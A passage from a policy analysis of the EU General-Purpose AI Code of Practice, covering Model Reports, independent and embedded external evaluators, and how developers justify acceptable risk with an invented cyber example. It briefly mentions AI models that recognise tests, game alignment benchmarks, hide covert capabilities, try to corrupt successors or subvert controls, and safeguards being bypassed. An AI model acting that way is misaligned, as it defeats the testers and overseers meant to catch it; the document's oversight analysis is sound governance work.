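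Official guidance could settle many of these questions, and recital (i) requires signatories to read the code together with any AI Office guidance on the Act. The European Commission's main web page on the code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, offers a fillable form for the Transparency chapter but mentions none for Model Reports. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets another part of the safety chapter, Commitment 8, which covers who in a company is responsible for risk. It includes a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, but no comparable checklist appears to exist for Measure 7.3 so far.

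In the meantime, signatories can use unofficial examples, though these don't show what the AI Office will accept. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, released a sample Framework into the public domain a month after the code appeared, with sections on standards for evaluations and the contents of Model Reports. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page reporting template. They wrote it for chemical and biological benchmarks but expect that extending it to cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward.

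## What must be said about independent external evaluators

Developers choose, run and score most of the tests in a Model Report, and they usually want to release the model. Appendix 3.5 of the code therefore requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test the model too. In the Model Report, the signatory must explain to the AI Office why it chose these evaluators, what access it gave them, and whether their findings influenced its decision to go ahead with the model. It must also include the evaluators' reports where it can.

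### Who counts as independent

The glossary defines an independent external evaluator as a person or organisation that does not depend on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates for money, operations or management. The evaluator must also be free from the signatory's control when reaching conclusions or making recommendations, and contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies must protect that freedom. The chapter does not define dependence or set a limit on fees, so it is unclear whether evaluators in several common arrangements count as independent.

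A paid contractor can qualify as independent, because the definition excludes dependence, not payment. For example, a security firm that earns 3% of its income from the developer and receives the same fee whatever it finds could afford to lose the client. A consultancy that earns 80% of its income from the developer could not, and would probably fail the test. The contract matters as much as the money, so a clause that let the developer rewrite the conclusions would disqualify even the security firm.

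Free access to the model does not by itself make a nonprofit dependent. Appendix 3.5 requires the signatory to provide access and computing power, so if these counted against an evaluator, hardly anyone could qualify. A large gift of computing credits for unrelated research would be different, since the nonprofit might be unable to replace it. The case of a nonprofit whose whole research programme relies on seeing new models early is less clear, because it may hesitate to publish harsh findings if the developer could leave it out next time.

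A government institute meets the definition of an independent external evaluator most easily, provided the signatory neither funds nor manages it. The definition covers only independence from the signatory, so an institute can qualify even if its government wants the country's AI companies to succeed.

The hardest case is an embedded tester, who works inside the company for weeks or months, often on its premises and with its equipment. The tester's employer pays the salary and decides the conclusions, but the company controls the building, the computer accounts and often the scope of the work. On a strict reading, that control makes the tester operationally dependent on the company. A more lenient reading seems better, because the code requires deep access for outsiders and Measure 3.5 allows companies to provide it on their premises.

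The definition does not mention personal ties. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, partly because of such ties. The article quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. The code would cover this only through its requirement for suitable conflict-of-interest policies. Such a policy should lead to disclosures like METR's, though disclosure does not remove the conflict.

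The AI Office is working on a more precise test of whether evaluators are qualified and independent. In June 2026 it invited experts to apply for a workshop. The European AI Office's *Call for participants* (2026) asked applicants for a record of high-quality evaluations of systemic risks or of influential work on how to govern them. The AI Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 attended the online workshop on 15 July. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, reports that the AI Office used the workshop to propose a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence.

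The response was positive overall, with some concerns. Participants suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence, the parts of the definition that matter most for paid contractors. The European Commission describes the published report as the AI Office's current views, which may change as the field develops. The Commission also refers to communicating "(parts of)" the system, so evaluators may not learn every criterion. Scores suit independence because it is a matter of degree, but the AI Office will still have to decide how low a score disqualifies an evaluator.

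The workshop was about evaluators that developers engage. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission may also appoint its own independent experts to evaluate a model, but the European AI Office excluded the requirements for those experts from the discussion.

### When outsiders must test a model

Appendix 3.5 applies to each systemic risk separately. A developer that has had its model externally evaluated for cyber offence still needs an external evaluation for loss of control, although the same organisation may do both. The duty applies only to the full assessment, as do the code's quality standards for evaluations, so the lighter tests during development do not require external evaluators.

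There are two exceptions. The first is for a "similarly safe or safer model", meaning one that poses no materially greater risk than an earlier model accepted as safe. The second applies if the signatory searches early but fails to appoint a qualified evaluator.

Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, and technical skill and experience in evaluating models. A virologist who has never tested an AI model would therefore need a partner who has. Evaluators must also have appropriate information security and agree to protect any commercially confidential information they need to see.

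A signatory must give independent external evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources, as Appendix 3.4 also requires for its own testers. The signatory may rely on evaluators' assurance that they have enough staff. Appendix 3.5 does not remove the signatory's duty to run background checks on contractors who might gain access to the weights of an unreleased model.

The signatory may not undermine an outside test by storing or analysing its inputs and outputs without the evaluator's express permission. A signatory that collected an evaluator's questions could train its next model on them, and the next test would partly measure memorisation. But Measure 7.3(1)(f) requires random samples from each relevant evaluation, so the signatory may need the evaluator's consent before it can supply samples from an outside test.

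If a developer finds its evaluator through a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and then gives the evaluator 20 business days for the test, these two steps take eight weeks. The developer also needs time to choose among the applicants, agree a contract and run background checks, so starting the search a month before release is too late.

### How much access is adequate

The Code's standard for outside access is hard to apply because "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* turns these into three access levels.

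| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Matching standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: testers put questions to the model and read its answers and chains of thought, including from versions without refusal training | System prompt, topics excluded from the training data, assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box: testers can also fine-tune the model and see how probable it considered each word | Also a detailed description of internal evaluation methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
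| AL3 | White-box: testers can also inspect and alter the model's internal activations | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 where, for instance, the decision to release a model depends on the results. It considers AL2 clearly feasible for today's developers. It argues for AL1 as a minimum partly by analogy with Measure 3.5, which requires companies to let outsiders test, after release, the model version with the fewest safeguards. Allowing this before release probably carries similar security risks and costs.

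Researchers proposed these levels and had to infer current practice from public documents. The levels also use 20 business days as a minimum, although the code gives it only as an example. As the paper acknowledges, a company that meets AL1 has not necessarily complied with the code, because best practice may not be enough for the risk in question.

Actual access has often been shorter. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week with each model, roughly a quarter of the time in the code's example. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

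Developers have reasons to limit the access and time they give external evaluators. An evaluator who sees word probabilities may be able to work out parts of the model's architecture, and one with a version that never refuses could misuse it. Controlled interfaces, on-site work and confidentiality agreements reduce these risks. The problems with long tests are harder to solve. A long test can delay a release, and if the developer keeps changing the model during the test, the version tested may be quite different from the one released.

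### What goes into the Model Report

Suppose the developer in the invented cyber evaluation hires a security firm, which repeats the 40 tasks with better hacking tools. The model succeeds in 44% of runs, compared with 31% in the developer's own test.

Measure 7.4(1) requires the developer to include any available report by the firm, for example as a link. The developer must respect existing confidentiality obligations and leave the firm in control of publishing its findings. Including the report does not imply endorsement, so the developer could argue elsewhere in the Model Report that the firm's tools were unrealistically good. The same measure covers reports by independent reviewers of how well the developer protects its models from theft.

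The word "available" leaves a gap, because the code does not require an evaluator to write a report. If the firm presented its results only in a meeting, there would be no report to attach. A confidentiality agreement, perhaps one drafted by the developer, might also keep a report out. The 44% should still appear, since Measure 7.3(1)(e) covers all relevant results of model evaluations, not only those from the developer's own tests.

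Under Measure 7.4(3), the developer must explain its choice of evaluator on the basis of the qualification criteria, which concern skill, information security and confidentiality. Independence is in the glossary rather than in these criteria, so a developer could describe the evaluator's expertise at length without mentioning that it is the evaluator's largest client, and the AI Office would have to ask to find out.

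If no independent evaluator took part, Measure 7.4(2) requires the signatory to justify how it met one of the two exceptions. This requirement is best read as applying risk by risk, because Appendix 3.5 imposes the duty to use independent evaluators for each risk and recital (i) calls for every measure to be interpreted in light of its purpose. A company that had outsiders test for cyber offence but not harmful manipulation would therefore have a weak case for leaving the gap unexplained, even though the literal wording covers only a complete absence of outside evaluators.

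Measure 7.3(1)(g)(ii) requires a description of the access and other resources that the evaluators received. In the example, the developer might report that the firm had 15 business days, a stated computing budget and access to the model version without refusal training, but no access to chains of thought. Alternatively, the developer can arrange for the firm to send this information directly to the AI Office when the developer submits the Model Report. The AI Office would probably learn more that way, since the firm knows what it asked for and did not get.

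Finally, the signatory must explain under Measure 7.2(3) whether and how the evaluators' input informed its decision to proceed. A useful entry would explain that the 44% result led the developer to raise its estimate of the risk from a stolen model and to strengthen its security before release. The signatory could also answer "The findings did not change our decision," but that would invite the AI Office to ask why a difference of 13 percentage points had no effect.

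### If a company finds no evaluator

The "fail to appoint" exception looks easy to exploit, because a company could offer poor terms, collect a few refusals and release its model without any external testing.

Several duties make this less attractive. The company must search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. It must then account for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer in the example learned from the outside firm that its own test had understated the model's abilities by 13 points. Without the firm, it would have had to allow for an error of unknown size. The company must also justify its use of the exception in the Model Report, so the AI Office could see if the search began only a week before release.

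Companies can still abuse the exception, because the code does not set a fair price, define "early" or require them to accept reasonable publication terms. They are also the first to judge whether applicants are adequately qualified, although the AI Office's scoring system could narrow that discretion. And the AI Office typically receives the justification when the model goes on the market, which is too late to organise a test before release.

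Whether a failed search is believable depends on the company and the risk. A large developer that already works with several evaluators would struggle to show that nobody was available to test for loss of control. A small company, or one that needs rare expertise, may find that the few suitable teams are busy. Gyges considers even METR, one of the best-known evaluators, understaffed for the role Anthropic has given it. The code allows small and medium-sized signatories to ask the AI Office for support or resources.

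### Access for researchers after release

Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 separately requires signatories to give independent external evaluators access as part of monitoring each systemic risk. An "adequate number" of evaluators must get adequate free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. This access includes both versions' chains of thought, if available. The only exception is for a model that is similarly safe or safer with regard to that risk, so a company that failed to find an evaluator before release must still give evaluators access afterwards.

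Signatories must publish their criteria for selecting applicants, and they may give fewer people access to the version with few safeguards than to the public version. They can provide access online, on their premises, on hardware they supply, or by making the weights available for download. Access under this measure must be free, but Appendix 3.5 does not specify who pays for a test before release.

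The measure also protects researchers. Many companies' terms of use prohibit attempts to get round a model's safeguards, so someone who reported a successful jailbreak could otherwise lose their account or face a lawsuit. A signatory may use evaluation results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and it may not train on the test data without express permission. It may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings, as long as they:

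- do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission;
- do not intentionally access or use confidential user data unlawfully, and handle any they come across with care;
- do not intentionally endanger public safety and security;
- do not use their findings as a threat;
- follow the company's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

That procedure may not let the company delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, from the day it learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only when exceptionally necessary, for instance if publication would materially increase the systemic risk. The company could therefore fix a dangerous weakness before criminals read about it, but could not withhold the finding indefinitely. Appendix 3.5 sets no such time limit for evaluators who test a model before release, so when they can publish depends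 on their contracts.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their organisations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had argued for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then, a misaligned model may already have caused harm while the company was using it internally, for example by trying to corrupt its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and evaluators cannot discover those procedures by questioning the model. Another difficulty is that models may recognise when someone is testing them.

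The code only partly addresses this argument, because it requires outside evaluators for the full assessment but not for the lighter tests that precede it. A signatory can therefore comply with Appendix 3.5 without letting outsiders see most of a model's development.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators, which resemble the code's, are expertise in assessing models, no shares in the company, and no financial or operational dependence on it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff have Anthropic equipment and workspace. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

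OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes pilots in which they will examine the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangements include dispute resolution procedures, conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month investigation by six of its people into whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

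| | Code, before release (Appendix 3.5) | Code, after release (Measure 3.5) | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Adequate for the risk and the method | Most capable version on the market, and its counterpart with the fewest safeguards | Employee-like | On site, within an agreed scope |
| Duration | At least 20 business days, as an example | Not fixed | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
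| Publication | Evaluator keeps control, within confidentiality limits | Company may delay by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | Assessors publish; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

OpenAI's terms fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it does not meet the pledge, but welcomes OpenAI's choice of credible partners for work that it was not forced to commission. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work, so readers can learn what it could not examine.

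The companies' right to redact what they publish should not limit what the AI Office sees, because Measure 7.7 requires an unredacted Model Report unless national security law demands otherwise. A METR review shows why this matters. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, relies on a version with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one, a draft internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark the conclusions that rest on non-public evidence. Outside readers cannot check those conclusions, but the AI Office could if it had the full text and the answers.

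Even generous embedded access does not automatically satisfy Appendix 3.5, which requires external evaluators to conduct model evaluations for each systemic risk. Transluce will mainly review tests that OpenAI designed, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports assess the company's reasoning. Both are valuable, but neither is clearly a model evaluation. Apollo Research's search for subversion fits the appendix better, at least for loss of control. For chemical, biological and cyber risks, conventional tests before release fit better. For example, OpenAI had outside teams use their own methods to assess GPT-5 in areas including wet-lab planning and offensive cybersecurity.

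Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The code only partly addresses this. A signatory that dismissed its embedded evaluators would still have to provide the AI Office with outside tests of its next model, unless an exception applied, but it could choose different evaluators and give them less access. The AI Office has invited experts to register for a workshop on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk, where it could clarify whether a tester who works at a company's desks, on its computers and within a scope it has approved is operationally dependent on the company.

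## How a developer must justify calling the risk acceptable

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead with developing a model, using it, or making it available to others only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Measure 7.2 requires the signatory to justify that determination in detail in its Model Report, including its safety margins, and to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The signatory must also describe how it decided to proceed.

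The code does not set a level of acceptable risk. Each company sets its own in its Framework and must justify it there.

### Where the yardstick comes from

A company first has to work out how the harm could come about. Measure 3.3 calls this systemic risk modelling, which Samwald and colleagues define as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise. One pathway for cyber offence might start with criminals paying for access to a model and end with a hospital unable to open its patient records. The company builds on the scenarios it has already written and takes into account its test results and what it has learned from past incidents, research and experts.

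The company then makes the estimate of probability and severity that Measure 3.4 requires. Take the invented cyber evaluation again, in which an outside security firm got the model to succeed in 44% of runs. Suppose the developer expects criminals using the model to get hold of an employee's account at 1,000 companies a year. It assumes that human defenders, who were absent from the test, would stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and that each of the rest would cost €2 million. Without safeguards, the expected damage per year would be

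1,000 × 0.44 × 0.5 × €2 million = €440 million.

The developer measured the 44% but largely guessed the 1,000. If the true number is 3,000, the damage triples. An estimate of "high" would hide this weakness, and "€440 million" looks more exact than it is, so the AI Office also needs the assumptions behind the estimate.

The company judges such results against the systemic risk tiers in its Framework. Under Measure 4.1, it may define these tiers by what the model tends to do or by the estimated risk, as well as by the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached, so a company whose model reaches the top tier has to define a higher one. Tiers are compulsory for the four specified systemic risks. For other systemic risks, such as those to public mental health, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

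Reaching a tier does not automatically make a risk unacceptable, because the company may be able to add the safeguards its Framework lists for that tier. The company must explain how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk. The code has no formula for the overall risk, although risks can make one another worse. A model just below its tiers for both cyber offence and loss of control may be more dangerous than it appears from either result alone, because a model that escaped control could use its hacking skills.

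The company must also leave a safety margin that allows for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out the model's full abilities, and safeguards that people or the model might circumvent or switch off. The code sets no minimum size for the margin, but it lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments as a consideration. If a company's last three models were 4, 7 and 10 percentage points more capable than its tests had indicated, a margin of two points would be hard to defend.

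### The premises of the argument

Measure 7.2 and the code's other requirements together call for an argument with five premises, although the measure does not prescribe a structure for the justification.

| Premise | Evidence that supports it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| The scenarios cover the risk | Incident records, expert interviews, open-ended testing | The company models the attacks it knows how to test and misses another route |
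| The tests measure the capability | Realistic tasks, human baselines, data from actual use | The tasks are too easy or too artificial, or the model recognises the test |
| Elicitation was strong enough | Fine-tuning, larger computing budgets, results from outside testers | Outsiders get more out of the model than the company did |
| The result lies below the tier by the safety margin | Scores with margins of error, the accuracy of past assessments | The uncertainty is larger than the margin |
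| The safeguards hold | Attacks by skilled testers, monitoring records, security reviews | Someone finds a way round a safeguard, or it stops working unnoticed |

The last two premises can partly substitute for each other. A model that is too weak to do serious harm needs few safeguards, and a capable model may be acceptable if its safeguards are good enough. But a company needs sound scenarios, tests and elicitation in both cases, because the quality of a safeguard test also depends on the skill of the people trying to defeat the safeguards.

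Anthropic's published risk reports contain real examples of such failures. The company writes these reports under its own safety policy, and no public evidence shows they are the Model Reports it files in the EU, but they make the same kind of argument. A cybersecurity blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests for automated AI research had saturated. Once a model solves nearly all the tasks in a test, its score can no longer measure further gains in capability.

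The same commentary describes a safeguard that failed unnoticed. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material, and raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". Any argument that relied on the classifier during those eleven months was based on a false premise.

Tests of a model's tendencies have a further weakness, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about this weakness, in a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6.

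### A cyber risk worked through

Suppose the developer in the cyber example wrote a Framework with three tiers before it tested the model. Each tier is defined by how often the fully elicited model succeeds in the network test. The figures are again invented.

| Tier | Success rate | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | Refusal training and monitoring of use |
| 2 | 50% | Safeguards that keep the success rate under attack below 20%; weights protected against professional criminals |
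| 3 | 80% | No release until stronger safeguards exist |

The developer justifies tier 2 by pointing to the professional security testers, who succeeded in 55% of their attempts. A model that succeeded in 50% would give almost the same ability to anyone who could bypass its safeguards.

The scenario behind the network test starts with a stolen employee account. Criminals could also enter through an unknown software flaw, so the developer adds a scenario for that and uses its exploit-writing benchmark as evidence. Without that scenario, the AI Office could have learned little about this route from a low score on the network test.

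In its first draft, the developer compares its own score of 31% with the 50% threshold for tier 2 and concludes that the model is safely below it. This conclusion no longer holds once the developer applies a proper safety margin.

| Step | Added percentage points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own score | | 31% |
| Better elicitation by the security firm | 13 | 44% |
| Margin of error with only 40 tasks | 11 | 55% |
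| Expected gains from updates over six months | 5 | 60% |

Adding the allowances in full assumes that every error goes in the same direction. The developer could instead treat the last two allowances as independent and combine them as √(11² + 5²), or about 12 points. This would give 56%, which is still above the tier 2 threshold and well below the tier 3 threshold. The developer therefore has to treat the model as tier 2, and its case that the risk is acceptable now depends on the safeguards.

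The developer cannot release the model on this evidence. Its testers got round the safeguards in 13% of runs, and the limit is 20%. But the developer underestimated the model in the capability test, where the security firm did better by a ratio of 44 to 31. If the firm did better by the same ratio at getting round the safeguards, the figure would be about 18%, and a margin of error of 8 points could take it to 26%.

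Measure 4.2 then requires the developer to strengthen its safeguards and assess the risk again. It limits the riskiest functions to vetted customers and adds an output filter. In the new test, attacks succeed in 5% of runs. The same adjustment for stronger attackers raises this to 7%, and a 5-point margin of error brings it to 12%, so the model now meets the tier 2 limit. At the 7% success rate, the expected damage falls from €440 million to €70 million a year.

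These safeguards don't help if someone steals the model's weights, because the thief can retrain the model to stop refusing and run it without the filter. The developer must also show that its security is good enough. Measure 6.1 requires the developer to specify which attackers it intends to keep out, including "non-state external threats". The glossary describes these as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company.

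A developer that offers the weights for download could not use this argument. Its safeguards would have to keep working after deliberate attempts to train them away, and if they did not, the relevant figure would be the 60%.

### When the justification would stop holding

The working above also shows which conditions belong in the report under Measure 7.2(2). The developer's case would fail if a new attack got past the safeguards in more than 20% of runs, if someone stole the weights, or if a product update let the model work for much longer on each task. It would be weaker if criminals obtained far more employee accounts than the developer assumed.

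Conditions like these are useful because the AI Office can check whether they have occurred. A company might prefer a vaguer condition, such as "a material change in the threat landscape", because a listed condition that occurs is a ground for updating the report. But the company gains little by leaving out an obvious condition, because the code also requires an update if other events materially undermine the justification.

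The developer must also explain how it decided to proceed. Its first draft would have led to a release based on the 31%, so it matters whether the decision-makers saw the 44% in time. The developer must explain how it used the external evaluators' findings and report whether other outsiders, such as governments, had any input. Measure 7.2(3) does not expressly require it to name the people who decided or to record objections from its own staff. Without these details, the AI Office could not tell whether anyone had challenged the argument before the developer submitted it.

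### Outsiders test a written justification

The fullest public examples of such a challenge are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out eight claims to show that misalignment in its models is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Three kinds of claim carry most of the argument:

- Ability: the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the skill to do serious harm unnoticed.
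- Tendencies: the misalignment that Anthropic knows about should cause little harm, severe misalignment that shows up everywhere is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and the kind that appears only in certain contexts should cause little harm.
- Protection: Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, although it calls this only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is both pervasive and unknown.

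The remaining claims are that Anthropic has considered enough threats, and that there is little risk of someone having deliberately made a model misaligned.

A safety case that rests on several arguments can be strong even if each one is uncertain. If the arguments about a model's abilities, its tendencies and the protections around it each had a 20% chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, all three would be wrong only 0.8% of the time. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that was good at acting covertly might hide its tendencies from testers and evade monitoring, so one mistake about its abilities could undermine the whole case.

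Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

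Jurkovic and colleagues did a lightweight review, relying solely on the internal version of the risk report, without the employee-like access that METR received later. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Their reasons matter as much as their conclusion, because the argument from limited capability is likely to fail first. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on limited capability in agreeing that the risk from the much older Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. That argument weakens with each new model, and the safeguards that would have to replace it are still in doubt. A Model Report that relies on it should list a substantial gain in covert capabilities among the conditions that would invalidate the justification.

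METR has also challenged Anthropic's case on automated AI research. METR's review of the February 2026 report, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR's review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This dispute concerns the premise, in the table of premises, that the result lies below the tier.

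Outsiders can only partly follow that dispute. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a regulator that saw all of it would have to use judgement.

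### Who decides what counts as acceptable

Anthropic chose the threshold in that dispute, and its August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to its policy. Martino Lena objects to the general arrangement in which regulators judge developers partly by criteria the developers set themselves. She argues that many of these criteria involve value judgements that better science cannot settle.

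One of her examples is the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released it anyway, treating the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. It said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. Tests can measure such a loss but cannot determine how much is acceptable.

A company may maintain two sets of criteria. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company supplements its main safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the document as necessary for flexibility. If a signatory used a weaker document as its Framework under the code, it would only have to show in its Model Reports that it met the weaker criteria.

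Measures 1.1 and 4.1 are the best reply to Martino Lena, because they require companies to justify their criteria and to show how using them ensures that the risks are acceptable. The tiers must also be "appropriate". If the developer in the example had put tier 2 at 95%, it would have had to explain why a model that outperformed professional testers needed only the safeguards of tier 1. The AI Office could use its enforcement powers if the explanation did not convince it.

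The AI Office can also examine the criteria before it knows the results. A signatory must confirm its Framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, and give the AI Office access within five business days after that. The AI Office should therefore have the tiers about a week before the release, and possibly much earlier. A week is short for a dispute about a new Framework, but the AI Office has more time to object when a company releases several models under the same Framework.

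Martino Lena acknowledges that the code requires companies to justify their acceptance criteria, but objects that they still have discretion over how much to justify and what counts as an adequate justification. This seems right. The AI Office can reject a poor explanation, but the code sets no figure for acceptable damage and no minimum safety margin that the Office could use to settle a dispute between two reasonable explanations.

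Calling the risk acceptable is also hard to justify because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught it to game them. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Measurement is less of a problem for cyber offence, where a tier can refer to a success rate, than for loss of control, where a company may struggle to define a measurable tier.

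Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points where developers make such value judgements. Developers would have to state their choice at each point and the principles behind it, but would remain free to choose. In the cyber example, the developer would have to present the 50% tier and the five points for future gains as decisions it could have made differently. The AI Office could then compare these with other developers' decisions and question the outliers.

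## When reports are due and when they must be updated

Under Measure 7.7, a signatory must give the AI Office its Model Report, which includes its reasons for releasing the model, by the time it places the model on the market. Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU. The signatory may send a public link to the report or submit it through a secure channel that the AI Office specifies. The signatory may redact only what national security law requires it to.

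A company does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. It could submit a long report in the morning and launch the model that afternoon. If the AI Office then found the justification weak, it would have to act against a model already in use.

### The interim report

Measure 7.7 also lets a signatory deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory provides an interim report without delay. The code does not specify how the AI Office judges good faith or whether a signatory must ask before using the extra time.

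An interim report needs to contain only the justification for calling the risks acceptable (Measure 7.2) and any changes to the wider risk landscape (Measure 7.5). It can leave out the model description, the evaluation methods and results (Measure 7.3), and the reports by outside evaluators.

In the cyber example, the AI Office would learn on launch day that the developer treats its model as tier 2 and relies on its safeguards, and it would see the safety margins. But it might wait three weeks to find out how the developer ran and scored its tests, or to read the security firm's report. Until then, it could not tell whether the figures in the justification came from a good test.

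The extra time does not postpone the tests. Measure 1.2 requires a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market, and Commitment 7 requires the signatory to create the Model Report before then too. On a strict reading, the extra time only lets a company delay sending a finished report. That would make it almost pointless, so the AI Office may well let a company use the time to write up tests it has already finished.

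### What makes a report out of date

Measure 7.6 requires an update when a signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification "has been materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

- A condition that the company listed in the report has occurred, such as a new attack that defeats the safeguards.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing time for each task.
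- People use the model in a materially different way, or companies have built it into different products. A customer might connect it to software that manages hospital networks.
- A serious incident or a near miss has occurred. A near miss is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.
- The assessment no longer looks accurate, perhaps because the tests turn out to predict real behaviour badly or because researchers have developed much better ones.

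The fourth ground also covers incidents with a "similar model", which the glossary defines by what the signatory knows from public or private information. An incident at one company can therefore require its competitors to update their reports.

An event on the list requires an update only if it also materially undermines the justification. For example, a new tool that formats tables would hardly affect the justification for accepting a cyber risk. The signatory makes this judgement first, so the AI Office may not hear of an event that the signatory considers immaterial.

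The deadline for an update depends on why it is needed. If a company deliberately changes its model, for example by adding a hacking tool, it must complete the full assessment and the updated report before it puts the change on the market. In other cases, such as when it discovers that the model could always hack better than the tests indicated, it should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for updating. Measure 4.2 still requires it to restrict or withdraw the model in the meantime if that is necessary to keep the risk acceptable.

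The AI Office must receive the updated report within five business days after it is confirmed. The glossary defines a report as confirmed once it has the approvals that the company's governance procedures require, so slow internal approvals also delay delivery. The allowance of up to 15 extra business days applies to updates on the same conditions.

An updated report revises the information under Measures 7.1 to 7.5 based on a new full assessment, although the company may reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. The report must include a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why. The AI Office can use the changelog to see whether the company has moved a threshold or dropped a test since the last version.

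### The six-month update

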